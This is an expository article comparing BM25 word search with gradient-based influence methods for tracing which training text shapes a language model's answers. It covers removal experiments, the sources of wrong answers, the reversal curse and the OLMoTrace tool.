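BM25 was far better than TrackStar at finding supporting text. In the web collection, its top ten included a supporting passage for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. Yet one training step on a passage from TrackStar's list raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much as a step on one from BM25's list.

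In the last row, sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, so BM25 would still fall short of TrackStar's 0.90 even if it returned only such sentences. TrackStar also led when Chang and colleagues tested only the top sentence in each list, with a rise of 1.90 points, compared with 0.89 for the labelled sentences and 0.81 for BM25.

Some of TrackStar's results show how a passage could affect a model's answer without stating the fact. For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, its top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, its top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. A model could learn from that passage that places often share a name with the person they honour. Other results look like errors. For the fact that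 Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and films.

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and over the course of training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. The trend might also come from the method, if gradients are less noisy in better-trained models. Only three models were tested, and the largest answered just 32.4% of the prompts correctly on the full set of facts. Even for that model, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had a larger effect than the labelled ones.

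The compression also makes it harder to interpret the MRR scores. For the largest model, the scores were still improving as the researchers kept more numbers per gradient, so BM25's lead might be smaller with less compression.

### Does the tail-patch test favour gradient methods?

One plain gradient step changes the query's loss roughly in proportion to the gradient product, as in TracIn. The tail-patch test therefore measures something close to what gradient-based methods calculate, at the same final weights, so BM25 might have scored worse only because of the choice of test.

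That cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient product most closely matches a single step but did not do best. In the web collection, the passages with the highest products, after correction for each entry's usual size, raised the probability by only 0.04 points, about a twentieth of BM25's figure. On the Wikipedia sentences, an uncorrected product scored 0.35, slightly below BM25's 0.41, and TRAK's choices lowered the probability by 0.02 points. A method can therefore use gradients and still do badly on this test.

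This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the test updated the model with Adafactor rather than with a plain gradient step. Adafactor rescales the gradient and usually also limits the size of each step. With such a limit, a long gradient moves the weights only slightly further than a short one, so a gradient's direction matters more than its length. TrackStar's score depends only on direction, so the test may still favour TrackStar somewhat.

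A more serious limitation is that the test comes after training has finished, so saturation affects it too. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training could still get a low tail-patch score.

The results on Wikipedia sentences suggest that this does happen. For facts that the model already got right, the labelled sentences raised the probability by 0.32 points, and TrackStar's had more than twice that effect. For facts that it got wrong, where it had most left to learn, the labelled sentences raised the probability by 1.10 points, and TrackStar's had only about 1.3 times that effect. The test can't show which passages mattered during the original training. To find that out, researchers have to remove examples and train the model again.

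### TRAK's removal test

*TRAK* reported an early test of this kind in 2023, using the real facts in FTRACE-TREX and an mT5 model with about 300 million weights. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42 on the benchmark, well below BM25's 0.77. To find out why, the researchers chose 50 facts that the model answered correctly and made three reduced training sets. From the first they removed the examples that TRAK ranked highest, from the second those that BM25 ranked highest, and from the third all those labelled as stating the facts. They then fine-tuned the model again on each set and averaged the results over eight runs.

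The researchers expected accuracy to drop most after removing the labelled examples, since no direct statement of the facts should have remained. Instead, accuracy fell by 34% without the examples TRAK selected, by 12% without the labelled examples and by 10% without those BM25 selected. These figures come from the paper's text, but its chart shows 16.5% for the labelled examples and 12% for BM25. With either set of figures, removing the examples TRAK selected had at least twice the effect of the other removals.

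The researchers concluded that TRAK's low MRR came from the benchmark and not from a flaw in the method. They called the search for supporting text "fact tracing" and the search for causes "behavior tracing".

Later work supports this distinction, but TRAK itself gave weak results when it searched a full dataset. Chang and colleagues obtained a similar MRR of 0.401 for TRAK when it ranked about 300 wrong candidates per query, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Yu and colleagues ranked the full training set, removed the examples that standard TRAK chose, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by only 8 to 10 points, whereas removing the examples chosen by better gradient-based methods lowered it much more.

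### Removing sentences that teach grammar

A question about a fact usually shares names with the text that states it, which helps BM25. Grammar is harder for a word search because two sentences can have the same structure but no content words in common. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn grammatical rules from sentences that do not contain the relevant construction.

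The researchers used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They trained five small models, each with 67 million weights, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their starting weights.

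For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues used hand-written rules to set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself. From the remaining sentences, they selected three groups of 60,000, each about 2.5% of the training data. The first group had the highest normalised EK-FAC influence scores for a sample of the BLiMP pairs. The second had the highest BM25 scores for the words in those pairs. The third was selected at random, but matched the first in sentence length and word frequency.

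They then removed one group at a time, trained new models from the same starting weights, and tested them on pairs not used in the selection. The table shows average accuracy for six of the phenomena.

| Example (wrong version in brackets) | All data | Random group removed | BM25 group removed | Influential group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig explored that grocery store [stores] | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
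| Tara thinks that she [herself] sounded like Wayne | 94.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 82.7% |
| Only [Even] Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves [herself] | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized [criticized Karen] | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
| Should I [I should] ever join? | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

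Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 group had almost the same effect as removing the random group, and the two results were within two points of each other for 13 of the 15 phenomena. The main exception was questions with "ever", where removing the BM25 group lowered accuracy by 10 points more. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", the models did better without the BM25 group than without the random one.

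The influential sentences were also specific to their phenomenon. Removing them lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing the sentences chosen for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. So the influence scores did not just identify sentences that help a model learn English in general.

The influential sentences resembled the constructions more in structure than in vocabulary. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, they met the structural conditions in the researchers' rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group. Their average BM25 score was only 15–33% higher than the random group's. For example, the sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for pairs like the one about the actresses. It has a plural reflexive that agrees with a subject several words earlier, but it lacks the relative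 clause that would make it direct evidence.

The largest drops are hard to interpret. They mostly occurred for phenomena that the models had barely learned, and some took accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that gets 3.7% of pairs right is consistently picking the wrong version. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and Dai and colleagues warn that for weakly learned phenomena, the removal may only have changed how the models respond to those templates. This concern applies less to the first three rows of the table, where the original models scored above 80%.

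The comparison was also difficult for BM25. Its query combined the vocabulary of hundreds of sentence pairs, including the ungrammatical versions, and the rules had already excluded sentences containing the construction itself. The experiment shows that shared vocabulary is a poor guide to what teaches a model grammar. It is weaker evidence about facts, where shared names matter more.

Five phenomena had enough direct evidence for a random 60,000 sentences of it to be removed. This also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential group did. On sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", accuracy was 90.0% after removing the 60,000 direct examples and 80.4% after removing the influential ones. However, this removed only 13–87% of the direct evidence, so the remaining sentences may have been enough to teach the construction.

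### Filtering a property out of the training data

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used retraining differently, to check which training sentences should count as correct results before scoring any method. The researchers trained one model on the full data and another on data from which they had removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences, as a group, had probably made the difference for those queries. A method scored well if many of its top ten results came from that group.

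The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They studied four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts. One phenomenon was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, filtering out such sentences lowered accuracy on this phenomenon from 86% to 54%, close to guessing.

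Sindlinger and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar, a cosine of gradients, and K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC. They ranked each training sentence by its score for the correct version of the query minus its score for the incorrect version. For reflexives, every sentence in BM25's top ten came from the removed group, compared with 30% for the best gradient-based method. BM25 matched the best gradient-based method on one other type of question and scored lower on the rest. The highest gradient-based score was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars".

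The ranking rule probably explains much of this pattern. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other cancels everything except the pronoun. BM25 then ranks sentences that contain "himself" at the top, and nearly all of those have the property in question. The same subtraction makes BM25 worse on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", so a sentence about French wine can score as highly as one about Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct version alone.

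A result from outside the removed group may still be correct. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both sentences contain a pronoun that agrees with the subject. They found that most of the results without the full property had a related feature like this. They did not retrain without those sentences, so they can't tell which ones affected the models.

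### Why removing a fact's sentences changes so little

The gradient-based methods also did poorly on facts. At most 35% of their top ten results named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues found that only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named both, while 66% named just one. About 22% had no full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight when the sentence contains little else. Smaller shares stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of Germany, or contained only a phrase such as "capital of".

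Removing the sentences that name both things also had a surprisingly small effect, which is evidence that K-FAC had not simply missed the source. The researchers removed all of these sentences, along with any that named only one of the two things if that thing had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the data. Among facts for which the full data contained at least ten sentences naming both, the share that the model had learned fell by 3.2 points for Wikipedia and 3.7 points for a different collection, Common Corpus.

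One reason is that the share of facts learned was already low. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer above all the alternatives in three different wordings. The full models learned 20.5% of the facts in Wikipedia and 18.8% of those in Common Corpus, so the share couldn't have fallen by much more than 20 points.

Gains on some facts also hid losses on others. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those. The net loss was only about 100 facts, so the filtered model must have got roughly 160 right that the Wikipedia model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering made some wrong answers less likely. For example, a model trained on few sentences about Warsaw may be less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer "Prague". Some of the changes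 in both directions may also be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and put the two training sets in different orders.

The filtered model still answered correctly for the other three-fifths of the 660 facts. Some sentences stating these facts may have stayed in the data because they used a name that the filter did not recognise. Sentences about very common names, such as France, also stayed unless they mentioned the other half of the fact. A model can guess from these sentences, for instance by learning which countries are common answers or which surnames are typical of a country. If it does, sentences that name only one half of the fact are real causes of the answer, and the high rank K-FAC gave some of them may be correct.

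### Replacing documents during pretraining

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this possibility with OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published both the training data and many checkpoints. Starting from an early checkpoint, they replaced selected documents in the next stretch of data with unrelated ones and repeated that stretch of training. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. They did this with models of one billion and seven billion weights, and tested facts that the original model had first learned during that stretch.

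Replacing every document that named both the subject and the object of a fact lowered the models' accuracy on those facts, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 points higher than always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would achieve. When every document that named either the subject or the object was replaced, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

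The second intervention was much larger, replacing 17–44% of the documents, compared with 0.5–4.7% for documents naming both halves of a fact. It may also have worked by preventing the models from becoming familiar with the names at all. Still, it shows that documents naming only half of a fact contribute to learning it, as K-FAC's rankings suggest. It also shows that what the models had seen before the checkpoint was not enough to teach them these facts.

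Nadkarni and colleagues then used BM25 to choose which documents to replace, and this time the effect was large. They took multiple-choice questions from three tests of general and scientific knowledge, again limited to questions the model had just learned to answer. For each question, they searched the stretch of data using the question and its correct answer, and replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. They did the same with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which compares texts by meaning. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

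| Model and test | Original data | DPR's documents replaced | BM25's documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, MMLU | 89.8% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 billion weights, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| 1 billion weights, SciQ | 89.8% | 59.4% | 48.3% |
| 7 billion weights, MMLU | 84.8% | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion weights, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| 7 billion weights, SciQ | 80.6% | 55.0% | 50.6% |

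Replacing the documents BM25 selected lowered accuracy by 12.7 to 41.5 points, in every case more than replacing those DPR selected. In the reverse experiment, the researchers took BM25's top documents from the following stretch of training and moved them earlier. Accuracy on questions the model had not yet learned rose by 7.5 to 47.5 points. This is the best evidence that BM25 can find documents that affect a model's answers.

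BM25 also found more documents that helped to answer the questions. GPT-5 judged the top 20 documents for each question, and across all the datasets it rated more of BM25's as relevant than DPR's. So in this test, the method that found more supporting text also had the larger effect on the model. In Chang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia sentences, however, Gecko had a higher MRR than BM25 and a smaller effect.

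Several differences could explain why the documents BM25 selected had a large effect here but little effect in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Nadkarni and colleagues studied factual questions, which share distinctive words with their sources, and their pool still included the documents that stated the answer. The BM25 replacements were also large, at a thousand documents per question, or between 3.5% and 21.3% of the data in total. And they tested models early in training, when a model is less likely to have already learned the fact a document states. The results may therefore not apply to a finished model, which has had many other chances to learn the same fact.

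Nadkarni and colleagues did not test a gradient-based method, so the experiment can't show whether influence scores would have found documents with a larger effect. Even without BM25's top documents, the models answered 47–76% of the questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing, so they must have learned many of the answers from other text.

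## Where wrong answers come from

The removal experiments above mostly covered correct answers. Wrong answers have several possible causes, and BM25 is more useful for some than for others.

| Cause of the error | What BM25 returns | What this leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned false text | The false text, if the query contains the wrong answer | Whether the model would have made the error without that text |
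| The data stated the fact, but the model did not learn it | The true statement, if the query contains the right answer | Why training on it had so little effect, and where the wrong answer came from |
| The model learned the fact but cannot use it for this question | The same true statement | Why the model can use the fact for one question and not for another |
| The model guessed from a name or gave a common answer | Text that shares words with the question, often about something else | What made this guess more likely than others |
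| The question has more than one right answer | Text that supports whichever answer the query contains | Why the model gave one answer and not the other |

An error can have more than one cause. A model that never learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually still give an answer. The missing fact explains why the answer is not "Canberra", but the model may output "Sydney" in particular because that name so often appears near "Australia" in the training data.

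### Wrong answers with support in the data

Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers from their eight-billion-parameter model. For each one, they used TrackStar to retrieve the ten web passages with the highest scores for the wrong answer. The language model that labelled passages in their other tests then judged whether each passage supported that answer.

For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, at least one passage supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were also correct, so the figure does not show that the model had often learned false text. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the reference answer was Australia. The top-ranked passage describes a Victoria Park in east London, and Australia has one too. For "Ricky Gervais works as:", the model answered "actor" and the reference answer was "comedian". The top passage calls him an actor in one sentence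 and a comedian in the next. Another prompt asked which country "City" is in. The model answered "United States", the reference answer was "Finland", and the top passage was about Many, a town in Louisiana.

In such cases, the answer key needs correcting more than the model does. A BM25 search would probably find support for whichever answer the query contained, though it might miss the London passage, which does not contain the words "United Kingdom". Searching for either answer would not explain why the model chose one park over the other.

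Chang and colleagues don't report how many of the supporting passages were false, so the 28.5% is not an estimate of how often false text caused an error. The labels are also uncertain, because the hand check found that the labelling model was wrong about more than one passage in ten. That error rate is large given that the model marked only 7.1% of the retrieved passages as supporting. When the researchers later prepared the wrong answers for publication, they removed clearly ambiguous questions and replies that ignored the prompt's format, which left 966 wrong answers.

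The 1,592 errors are not typical of the model's errors in general, because they underrepresent facts that all three of the models tested got wrong. Chang and colleagues limited such facts to 100 in each of six frequency groups, or 600 in total, so at least 992 of the errors must concern facts that one of the smaller models got right. Errors on the facts that no model got right may have a different mix of causes.

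The analysis used only TrackStar, so it doesn't measure how BM25 performs on wrong answers. Chang and colleagues searched only for the correct answers when they compared the two methods.

### Guesses from names and common answers

Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of the query, such as one of the two names. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often guesses from partial information when it is wrong.

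The answer "English" for the language of "Présent" may be such a guess. The website notice that TrackStar ranked third shares little with the query beyond "English" and a few very common words. BM25 would give most weight to "Présent", which is rare in a collection of English web pages, and would probably rank something like a French–English dictionary entry higher. Such an entry would help a reader correct the answer, but it would not explain the model's choice. The notice isn't conclusive evidence either. Chang and colleagues discuss it among their noisy results, because a passage that repeats one phrase many times can score highly even if each repetition is barely relevant.

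A model's answer can also be a guess based on a person's name. The model's answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was correct. The top passage was about a California professor named Alemayehu who writes about human rights in Ethiopia, and the second was a reader's comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither mentions Shumye. The model may have linked the first name to Ethiopia and then given the capital, which would produce a wrong answer for an Alemayehu who died in London.

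Guesses like these probably depend on thousands of passages, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A list of ten results from BM25 or TrackStar can only give examples of these passages. Counting how often "Addis Ababa" appears near Ethiopian names in the training data might explain more.

### Facts the model did not learn or cannot recall

A BM25 search returns the same text whether a model failed to learn a fact or learned it and cannot recall it. Calderon and colleagues separated these cases with their completion test on Wikipedia facts. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 with one billion weights, had not learned 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion had not learned 23%. In stronger models, most errors were failures of recall. These made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, even when it could reason before answering.

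Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had learned 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had learned, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

### The reversal curse

The best-studied failure of recall is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named after models trained on "A is B" failed to answer questions that required "B is A". They used invented celebrities, and also tested GPT-4 on real ones. It could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities on a list of 1,000. When given the names of those parents and asked for their children, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's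 son.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of its failures, but Llama 1 models had the same difficulty without any such training. A model can also reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem is not an inability to draw the inference.

With the answers included, the BM25 queries for the two questions both contain "Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and differ mainly in "mother" and "son". BM25 would therefore rank the same pages highest for the question that GPT-4 could answer and the one it could not.

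Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores depend on whether the description or the name comes first. They took the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with the name as the answer, and calculated how much various training sentences would influence it. Sentences that kept this order had a consistently high influence, even when reworded. Putting the name first reduced the influence sharply. The little that remained did not change when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it must have come from the name alone.

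The same happened with translation. In a model with 52 billion weights, a text that alternated English sentences with their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When each Mandarin sentence came before its English version, the influence fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because a network represents the words it has already read in its lower layers and works out the next word in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" therefore changes how the lower layers represent Pfaff and how the upper layers produce the presidency. Because the two sets of layers share no weights, this training would not carry over to the reversed question, which needs the lower layers to represent the presidency and the upper layers to produce Pfaff. The researchers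 caution that their scores estimate effects near the final weights, not over the whole of training, but Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry by training models.

### Can training remove the curse?

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because a few things are mentioned very often and most are mentioned rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on each text a second time with its words reversed, keeping names intact.

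In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on facts, many of them stated in both directions, then tested it on facts it had seen in only one direction. After ordinary training, the model still answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. The researchers then trained it to produce each full sentence after seeing a copy with some words hidden. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on facts about invented celebrities and 16.7% on sentences about nonsense words. When they never hid the name at the start of the sentence, accuracy fell back to zero.

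Ordinary training on "A is B" never requires the model to predict the name from the description, so the model has to practise doing that. Even after the successful training, the model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse was no more similar than for unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored two separate entries.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A model with one billion weights trained on this data answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none without the added sentences.

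They prove that this can work in a network with a single layer. Reduced to one couple, the network stores a table of four numbers:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | identity | reversed fact |
| Answer "Bob" | trained fact | identity |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the bottom-left number to 1. Gradient descent tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, meaning the one with the smallest sum of singular values (a measure of a table's size and complexity). In this case, the other three numbers stay at 0, so every candidate name gets the same score when the model is asked about Bob's wife. This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more probable than a random one. Also training on the identity sentences sets the two "identity" numbers to 1. The sum is then about 2.24 if the last number is 0, but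 only 2 if it is 1, because both rows are the same. Training therefore fills in the reversed fact.

The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". But the experiment is a clear case of training text that changes an answer without supporting it, because "The name of Alice is Alice" contains no information about who is married to whom.

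A model can fail a reversed question without being wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Canberra is a city" is true, but a model asked to name a city can correctly name a different one.

The effect on real facts is smaller in the newest models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its learned facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from nine points to two. When the models only had to pick the right answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. This differs from the result for invented names, perhaps because Wikipedia facts also appear on other pages in the opposite order.

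### Comparing the wrong answer with a corrected one

BM25 should be most useful when a wrong answer comes from false training text, because there is a specific document to find. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) tested this in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, using much the same planted errors that Wu and colleagues later used. They made four swaps, each changing one place name to another, in about 6,200 summaries of news articles, or 3% of the training data, and fine-tuned BART, a small summarisation model. For each swap, they picked five of the model's summaries that repeated the planted error.

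Their method, CEA, compares the wrong summary with a corrected version, in which "China", for example, becomes "England" again. They train one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another on the wrong ones. Each training example then gets the score

score(*i*) = loss(*i*; θ_correct) − loss(*i*; θ_wrong).

A high score means that correcting the error makes the example harder to predict, so the example is probably consistent with the error. The last step is to train a separate classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank the whole training set.

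The researchers gave BM25 the wrong answer as its query. The table gives average precision, which is 100 if every altered example ranks above every unaltered one. A random ranking scores about the percentage of examples that were altered. BARTScore is the researchers' comparison method based on the model's internal representations.

| Method | England → China | Wales → Scotland | Australia → France | London → Belfast | Mean |
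|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| TracIn | 5.70 | 2.66 | 2.44 | 2.05 | 3.21 |
| BARTScore | 8.96 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 3.39 | 3.91 |
| BM25 | 31.65 | 7.70 | 9.60 | 2.70 | 12.91 |
| CEA | 94.14 | 90.32 | 91.73 | 96.40 | 93.15 |

BM25 did much better than chance and beat TracIn on every swap, but its ranking would be of little use for cleaning the data. In the London–Belfast test, its AUC was 76%. With about 200,000 unaltered examples, this means that an altered example had, on average, about 48,000 unaltered ones ranked above it.

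Most of CEA's advantage came from the contrast between the wrong summary and the corrected one. On the London–Belfast swap, CEA scored 86.47 without the classifier but only 17.72 without the contrast. Adding the classifier and the contrast to TracIn raised its score from 2.05 to 86.83. Many training examples, such as any report of a cricket match, make the two summaries equally likely, and the contrast cancels out their influence.

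The contrast doesn't always matter this much. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar subtraction when they tested gradient-based methods. It was essential for reflexives and for words such as "anymore", but for facts the rankings were fairly similar with and without it.

CEA's near-perfect scores may also depend on the setting, since it did worse than BM25 in Wu and colleagues' tests on larger models.

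The comparison slightly favoured CEA, which received the corrected summaries when BM25 did not. But using them would probably not have helped BM25. Subtracting its score for the corrected query from its score for the original would leave only the score for "China" minus the score for "England". An altered example has "China" in the summary and "England" in the article, so it would rank below an ordinary story about China. Altered examples differ from ordinary ones in the mismatch between article and summary, which BM25 can't detect if it treats the two as one bag of words. An engineer could search for summaries that mention China when the article does not, but only after guessing what the fault was.

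### Removing the examples behind real errors

Ladhak and colleagues also studied errors they had not planted. In 18.05% of its summaries, a larger BART model trained on summaries of *New York Times* articles named a person who did not appear in the article. They corrected 20 of these summaries, traced the errors with each method, and retrained the model without the top-ranked training examples. The table shows how often the retrained models made the same kind of error.

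| Examples chosen by | 20,000 removed | 50,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 17.16% | 17.86% |
| BM25 | 16.04% | 14.81% |
| BARTScore | 15.00% | 14.27% |
| CEA | 11.90% | 5.24% |

Removing the examples BM25 chose reduced the errors. The study didn't test removing examples at random, but removing the 50,000 examples TracIn chose made almost no difference, so a smaller training set alone probably doesn't explain BM25's result. Removing the examples CEA chose had about four times the effect of removing BM25's, but the summaries then overlapped slightly less with the reference summaries.

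One error shows why searching for the wrong answer can miss much of its cause. The model began its summary of a theatre review with "Ben Brantley reviews", while the reference summary named Peter Marks. Many training summaries begin with the reviewer's name, which the article itself often leaves out. CEA flagged one that begins "Jon Pareles reviews performance by Devo", and another about a restaurant review by Joanne Starkey. These summaries are probably accurate, but they could teach a model to name a reviewer even when the article doesn't. A search for "Ben Brantley reviews" would rank articles that mention him higher, although the Pareles and Starkey examples could teach the same habit. After retraining without CEA's examples, the model wrote "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play" and named no reviewer.

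Omissions are even harder to search for. In a third dataset, models turned lists of facts about restaurants into sentences and sometimes left out a fact, such as that a coffee shop is family-friendly. BM25 was barely better than chance at finding the faulty training examples, perhaps partly because a missing detail leaves no word to match. After retraining, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 2.76% with CEA and to 5.08% with TracIn.

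### What a match for the wrong answer can show

The fairest way to use BM25 on an error is to put the wrong answer in the query. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a search for "Australia capital Sydney" would find a training page that makes the same claim, if one exists. A search for the right answer would find that page only by accident. Searching for the wrong answer gives an engineer a specific page to check and takes very little computation. It works less well if the model generalised from examples about other subjects, as with DATE-LM's swapped entities.

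A match does not establish that the text caused the error, even if the text clearly makes the false claim. People may call Sydney the capital of Australia because it is the country's best-known city, and a model may do so because "Sydney" appears so often near "Australia". The false page and the model's error would then have a common cause, and deleting the page would not change the answer. A very large collection is also likely to contain many false claims that the model never repeats. Searching for "Melbourne" as well would therefore help. If the search finds equally good matches for Melbourne, a wrong answer the model did not give, then the matches for "Sydney" do little to explain why the model chose Sydney.

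If the search finds no match, the model is less likely to have copied the claim from a particular document and more likely to have guessed or combined several facts. But the search may have missed a document that makes the false claim in different words, such as a page that describes Sydney as "the seat of the federal government".

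## Comparing the two rankings on ordinary outputs

Most of what a model writes is longer than the single claim that starts a search for the source of a wrong answer, and it mixes claims with stock phrases. There is no list of the training documents that a search should find for such text, but researchers can still compare the documents that a word search returns with those that an influence estimate ranks highest.

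### Word-for-word matching with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMoTrace in April 2025 on the website where people can try its OLMo models. When a user clicks a button below a response, the tool highlights phrases that occur word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search takes only about four and a half seconds because Ai2 sorted the data in advance. The index orders every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match for a stretch of the response, the software finds where that stretch would fall in this order and compares it with the entries just before and after. It discards matches contained in longer ones and keeps the phrases with the rarest combinations of tokens, about 23 for a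 response of average length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase.

BM25 only ranks the fetched documents at the end, using the prompt and the response as its query. A page that states the same fact in different words can't appear in the list, even if a BM25 search of the whole collection would have put it first. GPT-4o, which Ai2 used to judge the results, rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the prompt and response.

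*OLMoTrace* justifies the approach with a heuristic it does not test, that training text with overlapping wording is "likely to be influential". Its limitations section warns readers not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. Ai2 claimed more in its launch announcement, promising that the tool would help people understand hallucinations and debug models. When it released Olmo 3 that November, it wrote that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

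The programmer Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried OLMoTrace by asking the model for his own conference biography. The model's reasoning contained the false claims that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace returned documents unrelated to him, including one about a man called Matt Hall that contained the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". Such a page may have helped the model learn how people word biographies, but it doesn't explain why the model connected Willison with Anthropic.

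Matches also tend to fall outside the part of a response that someone would most want to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) asked OLMo 2 for moral judgements and traced its responses with OLMoTrace. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for some of the difference.

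Small changes of wording can also hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other documents share. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than fifteen, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was about 30 to 45 points below that of a competing method.

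### Confident text with no exact match

A model that predicts every word of a phrase with near certainty may be reciting its training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested this in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. They had the model continue 160 excerpts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects, five times each. They then searched the training data for every run of six tokens in which the model had given each token a probability of at least 90%.

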